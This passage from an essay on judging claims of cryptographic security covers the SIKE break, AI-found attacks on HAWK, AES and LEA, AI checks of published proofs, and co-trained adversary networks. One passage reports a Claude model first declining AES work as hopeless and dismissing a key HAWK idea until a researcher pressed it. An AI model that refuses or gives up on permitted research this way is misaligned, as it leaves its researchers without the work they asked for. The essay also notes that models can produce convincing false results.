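SIKE was a candidate in a NIST competition to find public-key methods that quantum computers could not break. It had survived three rounds of review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. The break was complete and took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

SIKE's years of review were evidence of its security because they ruled out many simpler attacks, but they were weaker evidence than AES's, partly because more people have attacked AES for longer. Public-key encryption such as SIKE also needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for whoever holds the secret key, and that structure may give attackers a shortcut too. Cryptography Engineering argues that too few people have studied even the older problems of this kind for us to be certain that no good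 attacks remain.

The number of years a system has gone unbroken is therefore a poor measure of its security by itself. A better measure is how many skilled people tried to break it, what they would have gained by succeeding, and how far they got.

### When the new attacker is an AI system

AI systems are changing how much effort an attack takes, and so how much an unbroken record is worth as evidence. HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review in another NIST competition. In 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview look for attacks on HAWK, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's key. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$,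 a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

Cryptography Engineering found it particularly concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than the human reviewers had. Other designs may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for, so a design's past resistance to human experts should now count as somewhat weaker evidence of security, especially if few experts examined it.

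The same model made far less progress against AES. It made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical and the full cipher remains unbroken. The model did much better against LEA, a less studied cipher for low-power devices. The best previous attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. This attack doesn't reach all 24 rounds, but the contrast between the two ciphers suggests that AES's reputation reflects real strength as well as a lack of effort by attackers.

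Surviving an AI system's attack can thus be valuable evidence, provided the system really tried. As with Eve, we have to ask why the attacker failed. Anthropic reports that Claude at first would not work on AES because it considered an improvement impossible, and its early runs concluded that there was nothing easy to find. It found the faster attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for genuinely new ideas. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

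AI systems also produce false alarms. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Mythos Preview found the faster AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was far easier to check because it runs on a weakened version of HAWK and recovers the key.

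Researchers also run the same searches on published proofs. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, highlights a benchmark in which models found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme, which is like a digital sealed envelope and should let the sender reveal only the message originally put inside. The agents found that the sender could open it to reveal any message. In all eight cases, the failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem, and the agents did not break the problem itself.

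Even an impractical attack can be a reason to trust a system less. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found with unreleased models, on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new public-key standards. Outside cryptographers calculated that breaking the encryption in use would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Anthropic still became somewhat less confident in the standards' long-term security. This is sensible, because finding one unexpected weakness makes it more likely that there are others.

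The lack of a published break may also mean less than it used to. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses that "have always existed" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the published literature which systems someone already knows how to weaken. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) measures readiness by the ability to change algorithms quickly, a sensible standard for any system whose evidence of security is that attacks have failed.

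Anyone who trains a new cipher can now give its code and weights to a capable language model and ask it to break the cipher. This would be a far better test than another adversary network like Eve.

### When beating the co-trained adversary is enough

Beating Eve is the right kind of evidence when the goal is to hide information from a fixed component of the same system, and Abadi and Andersen also tested this use. They generated sets of four related numbers, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The first three might describe a user, and $D$ might be a recommendation based on them. Alice saw $A$, $B$ and $C$, and had to publish an estimate of $D$ without revealing $C$. Alice also sent an encrypted message that let Bob, who had the key, make a better estimate of $D$.

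To measure the leak, they compared Eve with a "Blind Eve" that knew how $C$ was distributed but saw none of Alice's outputs. Eve's average error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's early in training, but this advantage had disappeared by the end. The public estimate of $D$ was only slightly less accurate than Bob's.

If Eve stands for an outside attacker, this result has all the weaknesses of the cipher experiments. But if Eve is the component that uses the public estimate, the experiment measures what the designer needs to know, though the designer should still check the result on new data.

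An average is also the right measure here, because nobody is choosing inputs to exploit the worst case. A company that wants its recommendation software to rely less on customers' ages can reasonably measure how much the software learns about age on average. That average would not reassure a customer whose data might be stolen, because an attacker could exploit the worst case.

Co-training is also a good way to find candidates for further study. An 8-bit CryptoNet has 128 weights, and after rounding, the cipher depends only on whether each weight is odd or even. That leaves $2^{128}$ possible ciphers, of which only about one in 60 billion billion is a one-time pad that Bob can decrypt. Training against the distinguishing Eve found such a cipher in each of 20 attempts. Checking each formula afterwards was far easier than finding it. A weak adversary can likewise quickly eliminate bad designs,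 so that experts spend their time on the rest.

### Questions to ask about a claim of security

- Which attackers does the claim cover, and what can they see, choose and compute?
- Did the testers train several new attackers against the finished system, and did they report the most successful one?
- What could leak without changing the attackers' score?
- How often does the same test catch systems that are known to be insecure?
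- Who tried methods that the training adversary could not use, and how hard did they try?
- How do the test inputs differ from those the system will meet in use, and how many more will it meet?
- If there is a proof, does the running system satisfy its assumptions?
- If someone finds a break later, how quickly can users replace the system, and what will they already have lost?
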